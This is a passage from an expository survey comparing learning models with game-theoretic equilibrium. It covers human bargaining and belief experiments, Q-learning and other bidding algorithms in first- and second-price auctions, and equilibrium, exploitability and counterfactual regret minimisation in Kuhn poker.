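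In equilibrium, the informed player makes its first choice at random with equal odds, whatever the table. This earns only 2.5 but reveals nothing, so the player can use its information in the second round and earn another 5. The opponent still has to react to the first choice, playing Right 75% of the time after Top. Otherwise, the informed player would gain by making the obvious choice from the start.

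According to Jacquemet and Koessler, people in Feltovich's experiment used their information too much and so earned less than they should have. Both learning models predicted that play would cycle around the equilibrium, with much less sign of moving towards it. As in the reputation game, each side keeps adjusting to the other, so informed players alternate between revealing the table and disguising their choices. People's play was consistent with this pattern and was not adequately described by equilibrium.

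Both kinds of learning model beat equilibrium on almost all of the numerical criteria, but neither kind was clearly better than the other. Reinforcement did better than every version of belief-based learning on some criteria, while at least one belief-based version did better than reinforcement on others. The results favoring belief-based learning are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because trying several versions and keeping the best is another way of fitting the data. When Feltovich applied the models to other published experiments, the ranking changed with the experiment as well as the criterion, though both kinds of learning model still beat equilibrium in most cases.

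Equilibrium did better in Jacquemet and Koessler's own experiment, at least at predicting informed people's average payoffs. The experiment used three types of game, in which the informed player should reveal all, some or none of their information. Each game lasted between one and five rounds, and people played each one 20 times. In the five-round version of the game above, always making the obvious choice earns only 1 per round on average, while hiding the table until the last round earns 3. Informed people's average payoffs agreed with equilibrium in most cases, and information never made them worse off. But their strategies were further from equilibrium in the most complex games, which payoffs alone would not have shown. They used information very accurately when it was worth using, but could not fully ignore it when they should have.

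### Bargaining for 50 rounds

Rapoport, Daniel and Seale (1998), in *Reinforcement-Based Adaptive Learning in Asymmetric Two-Person Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, had people play the sealed-bid double auction with the same partner for 50 rounds. The buyer was better informed in one experiment and the seller in the other. Bids and asks had roughly the shape that the linear equilibrium prescribes. The better-informed trader also took the larger share of the gains, and this advantage was significantly greater than in an earlier experiment that paired people at random. The equilibrium of a single round doesn't depend on how people are paired, so it can't explain that difference.

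*The information advantage in two-person bargaining with incomplete information* (Seale, Daniel and Rapoport, 2001) found that the better-informed trader took significantly more than the linear equilibrium predicts. In both studies, a reinforcement-based model accounted for most of the round-to-round variation in individuals' decisions.

This is weaker evidence for reinforcement than it seems. People's values change every round, and if they bid more when their value is higher, their bids are easy to predict from their values. In Parco and Murphy's version of the auction, fixed bidding rules with no learning accounted for 70% to 80% of the variation in buyers' bids. To show that learning matters, a learning model has to beat a fixed rule fitted to the same people.

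The model is the one-parameter bidding curve that Parco and Murphy later used, not Roth and Erev's model. It lowers a buyer's bids after a deal and raises them after a missed one, a kind of rule economists usually call *directional learning*.

In *Adaptive learning under strategic and structural uncertainty*, Martinez-Saito, Belianin and colleagues (2020) compared how well six learning rules, including reinforcement and belief-based ones, described people acting as buyers. The opponents were recorded, so only the buyers could learn. Sometimes the buyer faced one seller, sometimes two, and sometimes a rival buyer as well. Simple directional learning fitted best. In one condition, the experimenters scrambled the labels that told buyers which market they were in. Buyers then bid too high in all three markets, which the experimenters attribute to fear of missing a deal.

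None of these simple rules describes a trader who tries to influence what its partner learns, for example by holding out early to seem tough. *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, by Chong, Camerer and Ho, presents a learning model for repeated games with private information, where such behaviour is most likely to benefit the trader.

### Shading bids when honesty pays

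In an ordinary double auction, both sides gain by shading, which means bidding below their true value or asking above their true cost. Parco and Murphy removed the reason to shade by paying each side a bonus equal to half the gap between the bid and the ask whenever a pair agreed. Forty people bargained for 50 rounds, with new random pairs each round. Buyers' values ranged from 0 to 200 and sellers' costs from 0 to 100.

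With the bonus, the buyer earns its value minus the seller's ask, and the seller earns the buyer's bid minus its own cost. Each trader's own offer affects its profit only by affecting whether a deal happens. Suppose a seller with a cost of 50 asks 70 instead of 50. It gets the same profit from a buyer who bids 90, but misses a profit of 10 when the buyer bids 60. Honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other offer does better, whatever the other side does.

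Many people shaded their offers even with the bonus, although the instructions stated that an offer had no effect on earnings once there was a deal. With the bonus, 40.5% of sellers' asks were more than 5 above their cost, compared with 81.2% in an earlier experiment without it. Buyers' shading fell from 67.9% to 44.9%, but these figures are harder to interpret because honest sellers never ask for more than 100, so a buyer with a value of 150 could bid 100 without missing any deals with them. Altogether, people made 88.8% of the deals that honest offers would have produced.

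The wording of the instructions also affected how often people reached a deal. An earlier version described the payments as a price plus a bonus, and people reached a deal in 60.4% of rounds. The new version left out the bonus and told buyers they would earn their value minus the seller's ask, and deals rose to 67.7% of rounds. Equilibrium predicts no change, because the payoffs are identical. A learning model can account for the change only by giving people different starting values, and Parco and Murphy's estimates of those values did differ between the two versions.

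People did become more honest over time. A seller with a cost of 50 asked for 64.5 on average in the first 25 rounds and about 60 in the last 25, judging by the lines that Parco and Murphy fitted. Reinforcement plausibly explains why this was so slow. A shaded ask that leads to a deal earns as much as an honest one would have, so each deal reinforces shading. Shading loses money only when it prevents a deal, and pure reinforcement doesn't take missed deals into account.

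Parco and Murphy fitted their own learning model to each person's first 30 rounds and tested it on the last 20. It predicted the later offers about as well as the earlier ones, which suggests that overfitting was not a serious problem. But a model can score well on average and still rule out what a particular player does. Theirs could never produce a bid above the buyer's value, and one buyer made 31 such bids in 50 rounds, apparently trying to collude with sellers at the experimenters' expense.

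### Asking people what they expect

Researchers testing belief-based models usually have to estimate what players believe. In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) asked players before every choice how likely their opponent was to choose each action, and paid them up to 10 cents for accuracy. The game had two actions for each player and no private information, so the results are only indirect evidence about auctions or bargaining. In the main experiment, 28 people each played 60 rounds with the same partner.

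Their choices were best responses to their own stated forecasts about 75% of the time, compared with about 55% for the forecasts of fictitious play. Random choices would have matched 50% of the time. Nyarko and Schotter then fitted several models to each person and compared their mean squared deviations, where lower is better:

| Model | Same partner throughout | New partner each round |
|---|---|---|
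| Best response to stated forecasts, with noise | 0.126 | 0.121 |
| EWA | 0.198 | 0.171 |
| Fictitious play, with noise | 0.228 | 0.198 |
| Reinforcement | 0.247 | 0.235 |

Predicting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so reinforcement did hardly better than that when partners stayed the same. Nyarko and Schotter report in *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets* that the model with stated forecasts also predicted changes from one round to the next much better than reinforcement and EWA did.

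The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the winning model uses a forecast the person wrote down moments before choosing. Some people may have chosen first and then stated a forecast that justified the choice. Nyarko and Schotter checked whether asking for forecasts changed how people played and found little sign of it. Their results still count against fictitious play as a description of beliefs, because its forecasts soon settle down, while people's stated forecasts kept changing by an average of 28 percentage points per round.

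People's forecasts weren't especially accurate. They earned $4.26 on average under the quadratic rule that determined their pay, while the forecasts of fictitious play would have earned them $4.43. Under a linear rule, which doesn't square the errors, people's own forecasts would have earned more, $3.27 against $3.08. But a linear rule rewards exaggeration. If an opponent chooses red 60% of the time, the best forecast is 60% under the quadratic rule and 100% under the linear rule. People's forecasts may therefore have done better under the linear rule only because they were more extreme.

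### From people to machines

These experiments give good reason to doubt that people with private information play exact equilibrium strategies over a few dozen rounds. Equilibrium often predicted the general shape of their bids, and sometimes their average payoffs, but learning models usually matched their choices better. The experiments did not establish which learning rule people use. Reinforcement, belief-based and directional models each did best in at least one experiment, and Salmon's simulations suggest that some of these comparisons may have favored the wrong rule.

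These results don't necessarily carry over to software, because the people in these experiments played tens of rounds and a bidding algorithm may play millions. Better feedback alone can also change the result. Masiliūnas (2023), in *Learning in Rent-Seeking Contests with Payoff Risk and Foregone Payoff Information*, studied games in which players spend money competing for a prize. People's average choices matched equilibrium only when they could see what other choices would have earned and luck no longer affected their payoffs. Learning from payoffs explained this better than the alternatives, so the same kind of learner can end up near equilibrium or far from it, depending on how noisy its feedback is.

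People also bring habits to a game, such as shading their offers, whereas a Q-learner starts with only its initial estimates. A language model may have picked up human habits from its training data, but that doesn't mean it learns from payoffs the way people do. Fitting EWA to the hands of a frozen poker program would still produce a value for δ, but the value would be meaningless because the program is no longer learning.

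The identification problem is easier with software. An analyst can't erase a person's memory of the first 20 rounds, but can often copy or restart an agent and show each copy a slightly different past. For example, the analyst could give two copies identical histories of their own bids and payoffs, and change only the rival's losing bids. A pure reinforcement learner would choose each bid with the same probability in both cases, whereas a belief-based learner could respond differently. Running each copy many times would separate a real difference from random choice, without having to estimate δ from a single noisy record.

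## Testing algorithms that learn while they trade

An analyst can rarely be sure which learning rule a person uses, but in a simulation the researcher writes the rule, sets each bidder's value and can repeat the same auction a million times. In some simulations, two Q-learners that always have the same value for an item end up bidding far below equilibrium in a first-price auction. In others, bidders draw new values every round, and so have private information, and several learning algorithms come close to the Bayesian Nash bid. The two sets of simulations also used different algorithms, and the choice of algorithm seems to affect underbidding more than private information does.

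### One pair of bidders, two payment rules

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learners bid against each other in a million auctions, and ran this experiment 1,000 times under each of two payment rules. Both bidders always valued the item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In the first-price auction, the winner paid its own bid. In the second-price auction, the winner paid the loser's bid, so bidding 0.95 was a dominant strategy, because a lower bid would not have reduced the price and could only have lost profitable auctions.

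Under both rules, both players bidding 0.95 is an equilibrium. In the first-price auction, both bidding 0.90 is also an equilibrium, because moving up to 0.95 would double a bidder's chance of winning but halve the profit from winning. The learners reached 0.95 in the second-price auction, but average revenue in the first-price auction was only 0.24. The final first-price bids differed a lot from run to run, though the two bidders in a run ended up bidding the same amount. Each bidder earned about 0.38 per auction on average, compared with 0.025 if both had bid 0.95.

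These profits look like collusion, which economists usually explain in repeated auctions by threats such as "I will bid low as long as you do, and high forever if you don't". These Q-learners could not have carried out such a threat, because they remembered nothing about past auctions except their 19 estimates, one for each bid. The theory of repeated games doesn't explain the gap between the two payment rules either. It predicts that collusion will be about equally easy under both rules if bidders see each other's bids, and easier in second-price auctions if they see only who won.

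### How the bids stay low

Suppose both bidders in the first-price auction are bidding 0.30. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 per round on average. The discount factor is 0.99, so the estimate for this bid also includes profit from later rounds and settles at about 0.35/(1 − 0.99) = 35. Banchio and Skrzypacz describe a cycle that goes roughly as follows:

1. One bidder explores and tries 0.35. It wins every time at that price and earns 0.65, so after enough tries its estimate for 0.35 overtakes its estimate for 0.30, and it switches.
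2. The other bidder now loses every round. Its estimate for 0.30 falls until it tries something else. Lower bids lose as well, but 0.35 wins half the time.
3. Both are now bidding 0.35 and earning 0.325 on average, so their estimates for 0.35 drift down towards 32.5.
4. Their estimates for 0.30 still largely reflect the time when both were bidding 0.30, because the algorithm updates only the bid it uses. Eventually 0.30 looks better again. If both bidders return to it at about the same time, it really is better, and the cycle can start again.

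The losses in step 2 barely lower the estimate for 0.30. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, each loss at the bidder's highest-ranked bid lowers that bid's estimate by only 0.05%, because the update still includes the profit expected later. The estimate would need about 150 straight losses to fall from 35 to 32.5. With a discount factor of 0.25, two losses would lower it by about the same percentage. This is probably why lowering the discount factor brought bids closer to equilibrium in the simulations described earlier. Against a rival with fixed bids, the discount factor would not affect which bid eventually ranks highest, because today's bid would not affect tomorrow's profit.

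The payment rule determines whether a winner has any reason to bid less. If one bidder bids 0.60 and the other 0.30, the winner of a first-price auction could still win with a bid of 0.35 and would pay 0.35 instead of 0.60. In a second-price auction, it pays 0.30 either way, so it gains nothing by bidding less.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several other explanations for the gap:

- Second-price auctions may be easier to learn because they have a dominant strategy. But when the winner paid a mixture of the two bids, which removes the dominant strategy, the learners still reached equilibrium as long as the price was close enough to the losing bid.
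- Random exploration may find fewer profitable bids in a first-price auction, where a bid can win and still be too expensive. Letting the algorithms explore only the bids next to their current one removed most of this difference, but the results hardly changed.
- The second-price learners may simply never have discovered low bids. But when both algorithms started at 0.40 and explored heavily, the second-price bids climbed back to equilibrium and the first-price bids stayed low.

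Finally, they gave the algorithms an artificial tendency to try lower bids. Bids then tended to settle below equilibrium in second-price auctions too. This shows that such a tendency is enough to cause underbidding, though other factors may also contribute in ordinary first-price auctions.

The learners could have earned even more by both bidding 0.05, but they rarely learned to. While a rival is bidding at random, a bid of 0.05 almost never wins, so the learner's estimate of that bid's value soon drops. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added negative bids, which amounted to sitting out the auction, a bid of 0.05 won almost 30% of the time against random bids, and the learners settled on the lowest prices more often.

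The learning algorithms in first-price auctions never settle on one bid if they keep exploring. In a run of 100 million auctions with a small, constant rate of exploration, they mostly made equal, low bids, but the level of those bids kept changing. An analyst who watched only a few thousand rounds could easily mistake one stage of the cycle for the final outcome.

### Changing the algorithm

*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* reproduced the low bids and then replaced one or both Q-learners with other algorithms. One was Exp3, which keeps a probability for each bid and raises it when the bid earns a profit. Exp3 divides each profit by the probability of having made that bid, so a profit of 0.65 from a bid it had a 10% chance of making counts as 6.5. On average, this corrects for trying some bids much less often than others.

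Two Exp3 bidders quickly reached equilibrium, even though both still had a fixed value of 1. A Q-learner facing an Exp3 bidder did too, but more slowly. Most other combinations of standard algorithms also converged to equilibrium. The main exception was UCB1, which gives a bonus to bids it has rarely tried. Two UCB1 bidders behaved much like the original pair of Q-learners, but bids were significantly higher when a UCB1 bidder faced Exp3. Revenue also rose when two Q-learners had different settings.

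So fixed values alone are not enough to produce underbidding, which fits Deng and colleagues' theorem about mean-based learners. When the rival has mostly bid 0.30, bidding 0.35 would clearly have earned more on average than bidding 0.30, so a mean-based learner could not keep returning to 0.30 as the Q-learners do.

Rawat (2026), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, varied ten features of the auction and the Q-learners at once, in 1,024 runs of 100,000 auctions each. Every bidder had a fixed value of 1. Averaged over all the other features, first-price auctions brought in 0.819 and second-price auctions 0.813, which is no real difference. But the discount factor affected the two formats differently. Rawat's estimated effects imply these average revenues:

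| Discount factor | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Raising the discount factor reduced first-price revenue by more than twice as much as second-price revenue, as we would expect if slow-moving estimates help keep first-price bids low. But revenue stayed far above the 0.24 that Banchio and Skrzypacz found. Half of Rawat's runs had four bidders instead of two, half had a reserve price (a minimum bid) of 0.5, and none had a discount factor as high as 0.99.

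Rawat also found that starting estimates had no detectable effect on final revenue, although they had decided the outcome in the earlier comparison of Q-learners that started high and Q-learners that started at zero. The amount of exploration may explain this. Rawat's bidders began by bidding at random and kept exploring for most of the run, so they had plenty of time to correct bad starting estimates. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders explored in only 2.5% of rounds at the start and had practically stopped after 50,000 of the million auctions. An analyst with a bidding algorithm's code should therefore consider its starting estimates, discount factor and exploration schedule together.

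### Telling bidders what would have won

In the original experiment, bidders learned only whether they had won. Banchio and Skrzypacz also ran first-price auctions in which each bidder saw the other's bid afterwards and updated its estimates for all 19 bids. The learners then bid close to equilibrium, mostly around 0.90. The extra feedback breaks the cycle at step 4. While the rival is bidding 0.35, a bid of 0.30 would lose every time, so the bidder lowers its estimate for 0.30 even though it isn't using that bid.

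When Google moved its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price rules in 2019, it also began telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won. If bidders' algorithms use this information the way these Q-learners do, disclosing it should make underbidding less likely.

But Rawat found that revenue was about 0.03 lower in first-price auctions and 0.11 lower in second-price auctions when Q-learners updated their value estimates for every bid rather than only the one they had used. The experiment didn't investigate mechanisms, so it doesn't explain the disagreement. Sellers probably shouldn't count on disclosure alone to keep bids competitive.

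Banchio and Skrzypacz had a different worry about disclosure, that algorithms able to remember recent bids might use them to take turns winning. Rawat's results are mildly reassuring, because Q-learners that could base their bid on the previous winning bid paid slightly more on average than those that couldn't.

### Drawing new values every round

A simulation can add private information by drawing a new value for each bidder every round and having the bidder learn separately for each value. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* did this with three bidders, each using a separate Exp3 learner for each of 21 possible values. With three bidders, the equilibrium bid is about two-thirds of a bidder's value. After ten million auctions, the learners' bids closely followed this rule, and revenue matched the equilibrium prediction.

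With two bidders, the equilibrium bid is half the value. Feng and colleagues, whose convergence proof covers this case, also simulated two kinds of learner. One usually chose the bid with the best average profit so far for its current value and otherwise bid at random. The other used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network takes the value as input and estimates the profit from each bid, so it didn't need a separate table for each of its 100 possible values. Both learned to bid about half their value much sooner than the proof guarantees.

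Most of this evidence doesn't show that redrawing the values made the difference, because Exp3 reaches equilibrium with fixed values too. The deep Q-learning result is more informative, since a simpler form of Q-learning produced the low bids. Redrawing the values could plausibly help because the cycle of low bids requires two bidders to match each other. When values vary, the rival's bid changes from round to round, so there is no single bid to match. A return to lower prices would also require the estimates for many different values to change at about the same time.

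Rawat compares fixed and redrawn values more directly, but the comparison is less conclusive than it looks. Q-learning produced revenue within 10% of equilibrium in 32.4% of runs with fixed values and 82.3% of runs with redrawn values. The second figure seems too high, because half of the runs had two bidders, and other results in the paper imply that two bidders with redrawn values paid about 0.40 on average, a fifth more than the equilibrium revenue of 0.33. These runs also used starting estimates of zero and a discount factor of 0.95, and each loss lowered the estimate for a favourite bid ten times as fast as in Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiment. With these settings, the algorithms might have avoided very low bids even if values had been fixed.

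In some of Rawat's runs, a bidder's value also depended on what its rivals knew, so the winner's curse could arise. In the most extreme version with two bidders, each received a private signal between 0 and 1, and the item was worth the average of the two signals to both. Suppose both bid half their signal, which is the equilibrium, and one has a signal of 0.8. It wins when the other's signal is below 0.8, which means the other's signal averages 0.4 when it wins. The item is then worth 0.6 on average, not the 0.65 that the bidder would expect if it ignored what winning implies about the other's signal. A Q-learner doesn't have to calculate this, because it records its actual profit after each win. It can learn to allow for the winner's curse by winning often enough, provided that it finds out what the item was worth.

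With two bidders, equilibrium revenue is the same however much their values depend on each other. With four, it falls from 0.60 when values are fully private to 0.50 when they depend on each other most. Rawat found no statistically significant effect among Q-learners, although the result only just missed the usual threshold. Revenue fell by a statistically significant amount with two other algorithms, LinUCB and Thompson sampling. Both predict the profit from each bid as a linear function of the bidder's signal. LinUCB favours bids whose profit is still uncertain, and Thompson sampling adds to each prediction a random error that shrinks as data accumulates.

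### Revenue under each payment rule

If two bidders have independent values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, average revenue in equilibrium is 1/3 in both second-price and first-price auctions. In the second-price auction, both bid their value and the winner pays the lower one, which averages 1/3. In the first-price auction, both bid half their value, so the winner pays half the higher value, which averages 2/3, and revenue again averages 1/3. The learners in Feng and colleagues' simulations came close to these bids in both auctions, so their revenue should also be close to 1/3.

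Rawat's learners did not always match this prediction. The table shows average revenue in the last 1,000 auctions, calculated from Rawat's estimated effects. The equilibrium figures are for auctions without a reserve price and are averaged over the different degrees of dependence between values.

| | Two bidders, first-price | Two bidders, second-price | Four bidders, first-price | Four bidders, second-price |
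|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Q-learning | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| LinUCB | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

With two bidders, the payment rule made almost no difference to revenue under Q-learning and Thompson sampling, as equilibrium predicts, but revenue was higher than predicted. Bids had to be multiples of 0.1, and rounding up to the next step could explain part of the excess in first-price auctions. Half of the LinUCB and Thompson sampling runs also had a reserve price of 0.3, which would raise equilibrium revenue from 0.33 to 0.39 with two bidders and fully private values.

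With four bidders, all three algorithms paid clearly less under first-price rules than under second-price rules. A seller who relied on the equilibrium prediction that both rules raise the same revenue would have lost between 0.10 and 0.15 per auction by choosing first-price. Adding two bidders raised revenue under both rules with every algorithm, and in second-price auctions the increase was always larger than the effect of switching rules.

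The period over which a seller measures revenue also matters. When two bidders bid at random, the seller earns about 2/3 on average in a first-price auction and 1/3 in a second-price auction, so early exploration makes first-price auctions look lucrative. Over Rawat's full Q-learning runs with two bidders, revenue averaged 0.533 in first-price auctions and 0.461 in second-price auctions, although the two were almost equal by the end. A short trial of a new auction format could easily mislead a seller.

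### Bidders that manage a budget

So far, every algorithm has tried to maximise its profit. Advertisers often give an intermediary a fixed budget instead and judge it by its return on investment, which is profit divided by price. This changes the equilibrium. With two bidders, uniform values and a minimum bid of 0.05, *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* derives a first-price equilibrium bid of

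v / (1 + ln(v/0.05))

An agent with a value of $80 would therefore bid only about $21, because a lower price improves the return even if the agent wins less often. In a second-price auction, it would still bid its full value. This makes equilibrium revenue lower under first-price rules, and simulations with three Exp3 bidders showed the same pattern. Low first-price revenue can result from an unusual objective rather than from collusion or a failure to learn.

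According to Rawat, the main bidding systems on large advertising platforms use *pacing*, which adjusts bids to spend a budget at a steady rate. In one common version, the agent bids its value divided by a number that rises when the agent spends too fast and falls when it spends too slowly. Suppose the agent aims to spend 0.25 per auction over 1,000 auctions. By Rawat's formula, it lowers its next bids by about 0.5% after winning and paying 0.40, and raises them by about 0.8% after losing. A reinforcement model would predict the opposite response to a profitable win, so it would describe this agent poorly, even though the agent adjusts its bids after every auction.

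Pacing also reversed the ranking of the payment rules. First-price auctions brought in 9% more revenue than second-price auctions with one pacing method and 29% more with another. A pacing agent adjusts its bids to how fast it is spending and ignores how little it could have paid and still won. If two agents with ample budgets bid their full values of $80 and $50, a first-price auction earns $80 and a second-price auction earns $50. Consistent with this, the advantage of first-price auctions under the second method came mainly from runs with large budgets. With tight budgets, the two rules earned similar amounts.

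### Inferring values from bids

Sellers and regulators often see bids but not values. If they assume the two-bidder equilibrium with uniform values, they can estimate each bidder's value by doubling its bid, so a bid of 0.30 implies a value of 0.60. But Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price learners often bid around 0.30 when their value was 1. If they knew that both bidders had the same fixed value, the equilibrium estimate would be even worse. Each bidder would then bid just below its value in equilibrium, so a bid of 0.30 would imply a value of only 0.35 or 0.40.

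The analyst can't tell the two cases apart from average bids, because equilibrium bidders with uniform values bid 0.25 on average, almost exactly what the Q-learners bid. The difference matters because switching to a second-price auction would leave revenue at 1/3 with equilibrium bidders but raise it from 0.24 to 0.95 with the Q-learners. To distinguish them, the analyst needs to look at both bids in each auction. Equilibrium bids would be spread between 0 and 0.5 and unrelated to each other, whereas the Q-learners bid the same amount as each other most of the time.

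Another approach is to assume that bidders have low regret, without assuming that they are in equilibrium. Feng and colleagues cite *Econometrics for Learning Agents* by Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), which studies how to infer advertisers' values in this way. The basic logic is simple. Suppose an agent bids $30 in every auction and wins 60% of them. The record of rival bids shows that $20 would have won 40% of the time and $40 would have won 80%. If the agent's value is v, its average profit from each bid is:

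- $20: 0.4 × (v − 20)
- $30: 0.6 × (v − 30)
- $40: 0.8 × (v − 40)

Bidding $30 is at least as good as bidding $20 only if v is at least $50, and at least as good as bidding $40 only if v is at most $70. An agent with no regret must therefore have a value between $50 and $70. This range includes the equilibrium estimate of $60, but the analyst didn't need to know the prior or assume anything about how the rival bids. If the agent is still learning, the analyst can allow for some regret. Allowing $2 per auction widens the range to $40–$80.

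This method fails badly on the Q-learners. Suppose both bid 0.30 in every auction and each wins half of them. A bidder with value v earns an average of (v − 0.30)/2 per auction, but could have earned v − 0.35 by always bidding 0.35. It has no regret only if v is at most 0.40, so the method would rule out the true value of 1. At that value, the bidder's regret is 0.30 per auction, almost as much as the 0.35 it earns.

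The analyst can't check for low regret from the bids alone, because calculating regret requires the bidder's value. An analyst who has a copy of the algorithm can assign it a value, let it bid against copies of itself and against other algorithms, and measure its regret in each case. Both kinds of opponent matter, because a Q-learner that has high regret against a copy of itself may have very little against Exp3.

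## Testing agents in poker and other hidden-card games

Unlike the bidding algorithms, most strong poker programs no longer learn while they play, so what matters is how close their strategy is to equilibrium. In a small enough game, we can calculate that distance exactly.

### Why a jack sometimes has to bluff

Kuhn poker has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and get one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player can bet another chip or check (decline to bet). If the first player checks, the second has the same choice. A player who faces a bet can call by matching it, or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. A player wins or loses two chips after a call and one chip otherwise.

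Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, list the probabilities with which players bet or call in equilibrium:

| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player bets | α | 0 | 3α |
| First player calls after checking | 0 | 1/3 + α | 1 |
| Second player bets after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player calls a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

The first player can use any α from 0 to 1/3, so there are infinitely many equilibria, but the second player's strategy is the same in all of them.

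Suppose the second player holds a jack and the first player has checked. Checking always loses a chip, because both other cards are higher. If the second player never bet a jack, a bet would always mean a king, so the first player would fold every queen. Betting a jack would then lose less on average than checking. But if the second player bet every jack, the first player would call with every queen, and bluffing would lose two chips each time. When the second player bluffs with a third of its jacks, three out of four bets come from kings. Calling with a queen then wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two otherwise, an average loss of one chip, the same as folding.

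The first player can avoid bluffing by setting α to 0, but it must then check its kings too. Under that strategy it always checks, and the six possible deals turn out as follows:

| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 |

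The results add up to −1/3. The deals are equally likely, so the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, as it does in every other equilibrium.

### What a draw with an equilibrium player can hide

The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much a perfect opponent could gain against it beyond the game's equilibrium value. Suppose the second player never bluffs but otherwise follows the table. A first player who knows this can fold every queen to a bet and bet every king, winning 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18. The second player's exploitability is therefore 1/9 of a chip per hand.

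Against an equilibrium opponent, however, the second player loses nothing by never bluffing, because betting and checking a jack earn the same on average. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, call this a frequency mistake, which means using an equilibrium action too often or too rarely. Equilibrium players never call with a jack, and doing so loses chips even against them. A match against an equilibrium player can therefore reveal bad calls but not missing bluffs.

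### Counterfactual regret minimisation on one decision

*Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR) finds an equilibrium by having a program play against itself. It keeps a separate record for each combination of card and betting history. In each round, it does the following at every decision:

1. It calculates what each action would earn on average against the opponent's current strategy.
2. It subtracts the average payoff of the player's current mix of actions. The difference is the action's regret for that round.
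3. It adds this regret to the action's running total.
4. In the next round, it chooses among the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals, and gives the others a probability of zero.

If both players start by choosing every action with equal probability, a first player who opens with a bet while holding a jack earns −0.5 on average, because the opponent calls half the time. Checking earns −1.25, because the player will sometimes make the mistake of calling a later bet. Choosing equally between the two therefore earns −0.875, so betting has a regret of 0.375 and checking has a regret of −0.375.

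| Round | Chance of bluffing | Payoff of betting | Payoff of checking | Total regret for betting | Total regret for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 100% | −2 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 37.5% | −2 | −1 | −0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 0% | | | | |

In round 2, the player bluffs with every jack, but the opponent has learned to call with every queen and king. This makes bluffing look unprofitable, and the player stops by round 4. If it keeps bluffing too rarely, the opponent will learn to fold queens, which will make bluffing attractive again.

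The strategy in any one round may never settle, but the average over all rounds approaches equilibrium. After four rounds, the player has bluffed with an average of 47% of its jacks, still above the equilibrium maximum of 33%. When averaging strategies for later decisions, CFR weights each round by how likely the player's own earlier moves were to lead to that decision.

The word "counterfactual" refers to how CFR handles decisions that a player's own earlier moves keep it from reaching. In round 2, the first player always bets its queens, so it never has to decide whether to call with a queen after checking. CFR still updates that decision as if the player had tried to reach it, and it also counts what unchosen actions would have earned. It therefore avoids two of the problems that a pure reinforcement learner can have.

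A learning model thus describes the program's training, while equilibrium describes how the finished program plays. An analyst needs the regrets from rounds 1 and 2 to predict round 3, but needs only the average strategy to predict how the finished program will play a jack against a customer.

Bad early rounds can affect the average for a long time. A popular variant, CFR+, gives later rounds more weight and resets negative regret totals to zero. In the example, the reset alone would reduce bluffing in round 3 from 37.5% to 27%. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the code of CFR and kept the versions that produced the least exploitable strategies. In 15 of 18 games, the best version had the lowest exploitability of all the methods compared. Its most important change was to leave the first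 500 of 1,000 rounds out of the average. Without that change, exploitability was typically about a hundred times higher on games the search had not used.

### Making self-play settle

In plain self-play, an agent trains against its latest copy and keeps only its latest strategy, so its strategy can cycle as the bluffing did. Averaging its strategies over time instead is easy when each is a table of probabilities, but much harder when each is a large neural network.

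Regularised methods aim to make the latest strategy itself settle. They subtract a penalty from the agent's payoff when its strategy moves away from a reference strategy. With the usual penalty, the best choice gives each action a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(λ × expected payoff)

where a larger λ means a weaker penalty. If the reference strategy chooses every action equally often, this is the logit rule, and the point where both players settle is a quantal response equilibrium. In round 2 above, betting a jack earned −2 and checking earned −1. An exact best response would never bluff, but with λ at 1 the agent bluffs 27% of the time. A small change in one player's strategy now causes only a small change in the other's response, so the two can settle instead of overreacting to each other.

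Players in a quantal response equilibrium still make mistakes. To remove these mistakes, developers can train again with the strategy just reached as the new reference. If bluffing still earned one chip less than checking, its probability would fall from 27% to 12%. If the two actions earned the same, their probabilities would not change, which preserves the random choices that equilibrium requires. DeepMind's DeepNash used this method in 2022 to reach expert human level at Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces.

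### From small games to large ones

Researchers have come very close to solving one form of poker that people play competitively. In 2015, the University of Alberta's program Cepheus learned a strategy for two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the size of each bet is fixed. Even a perfect opponent could win only about 0.001 big blinds per hand from it. (The big blind is a forced bet that serves as the unit of winnings.)

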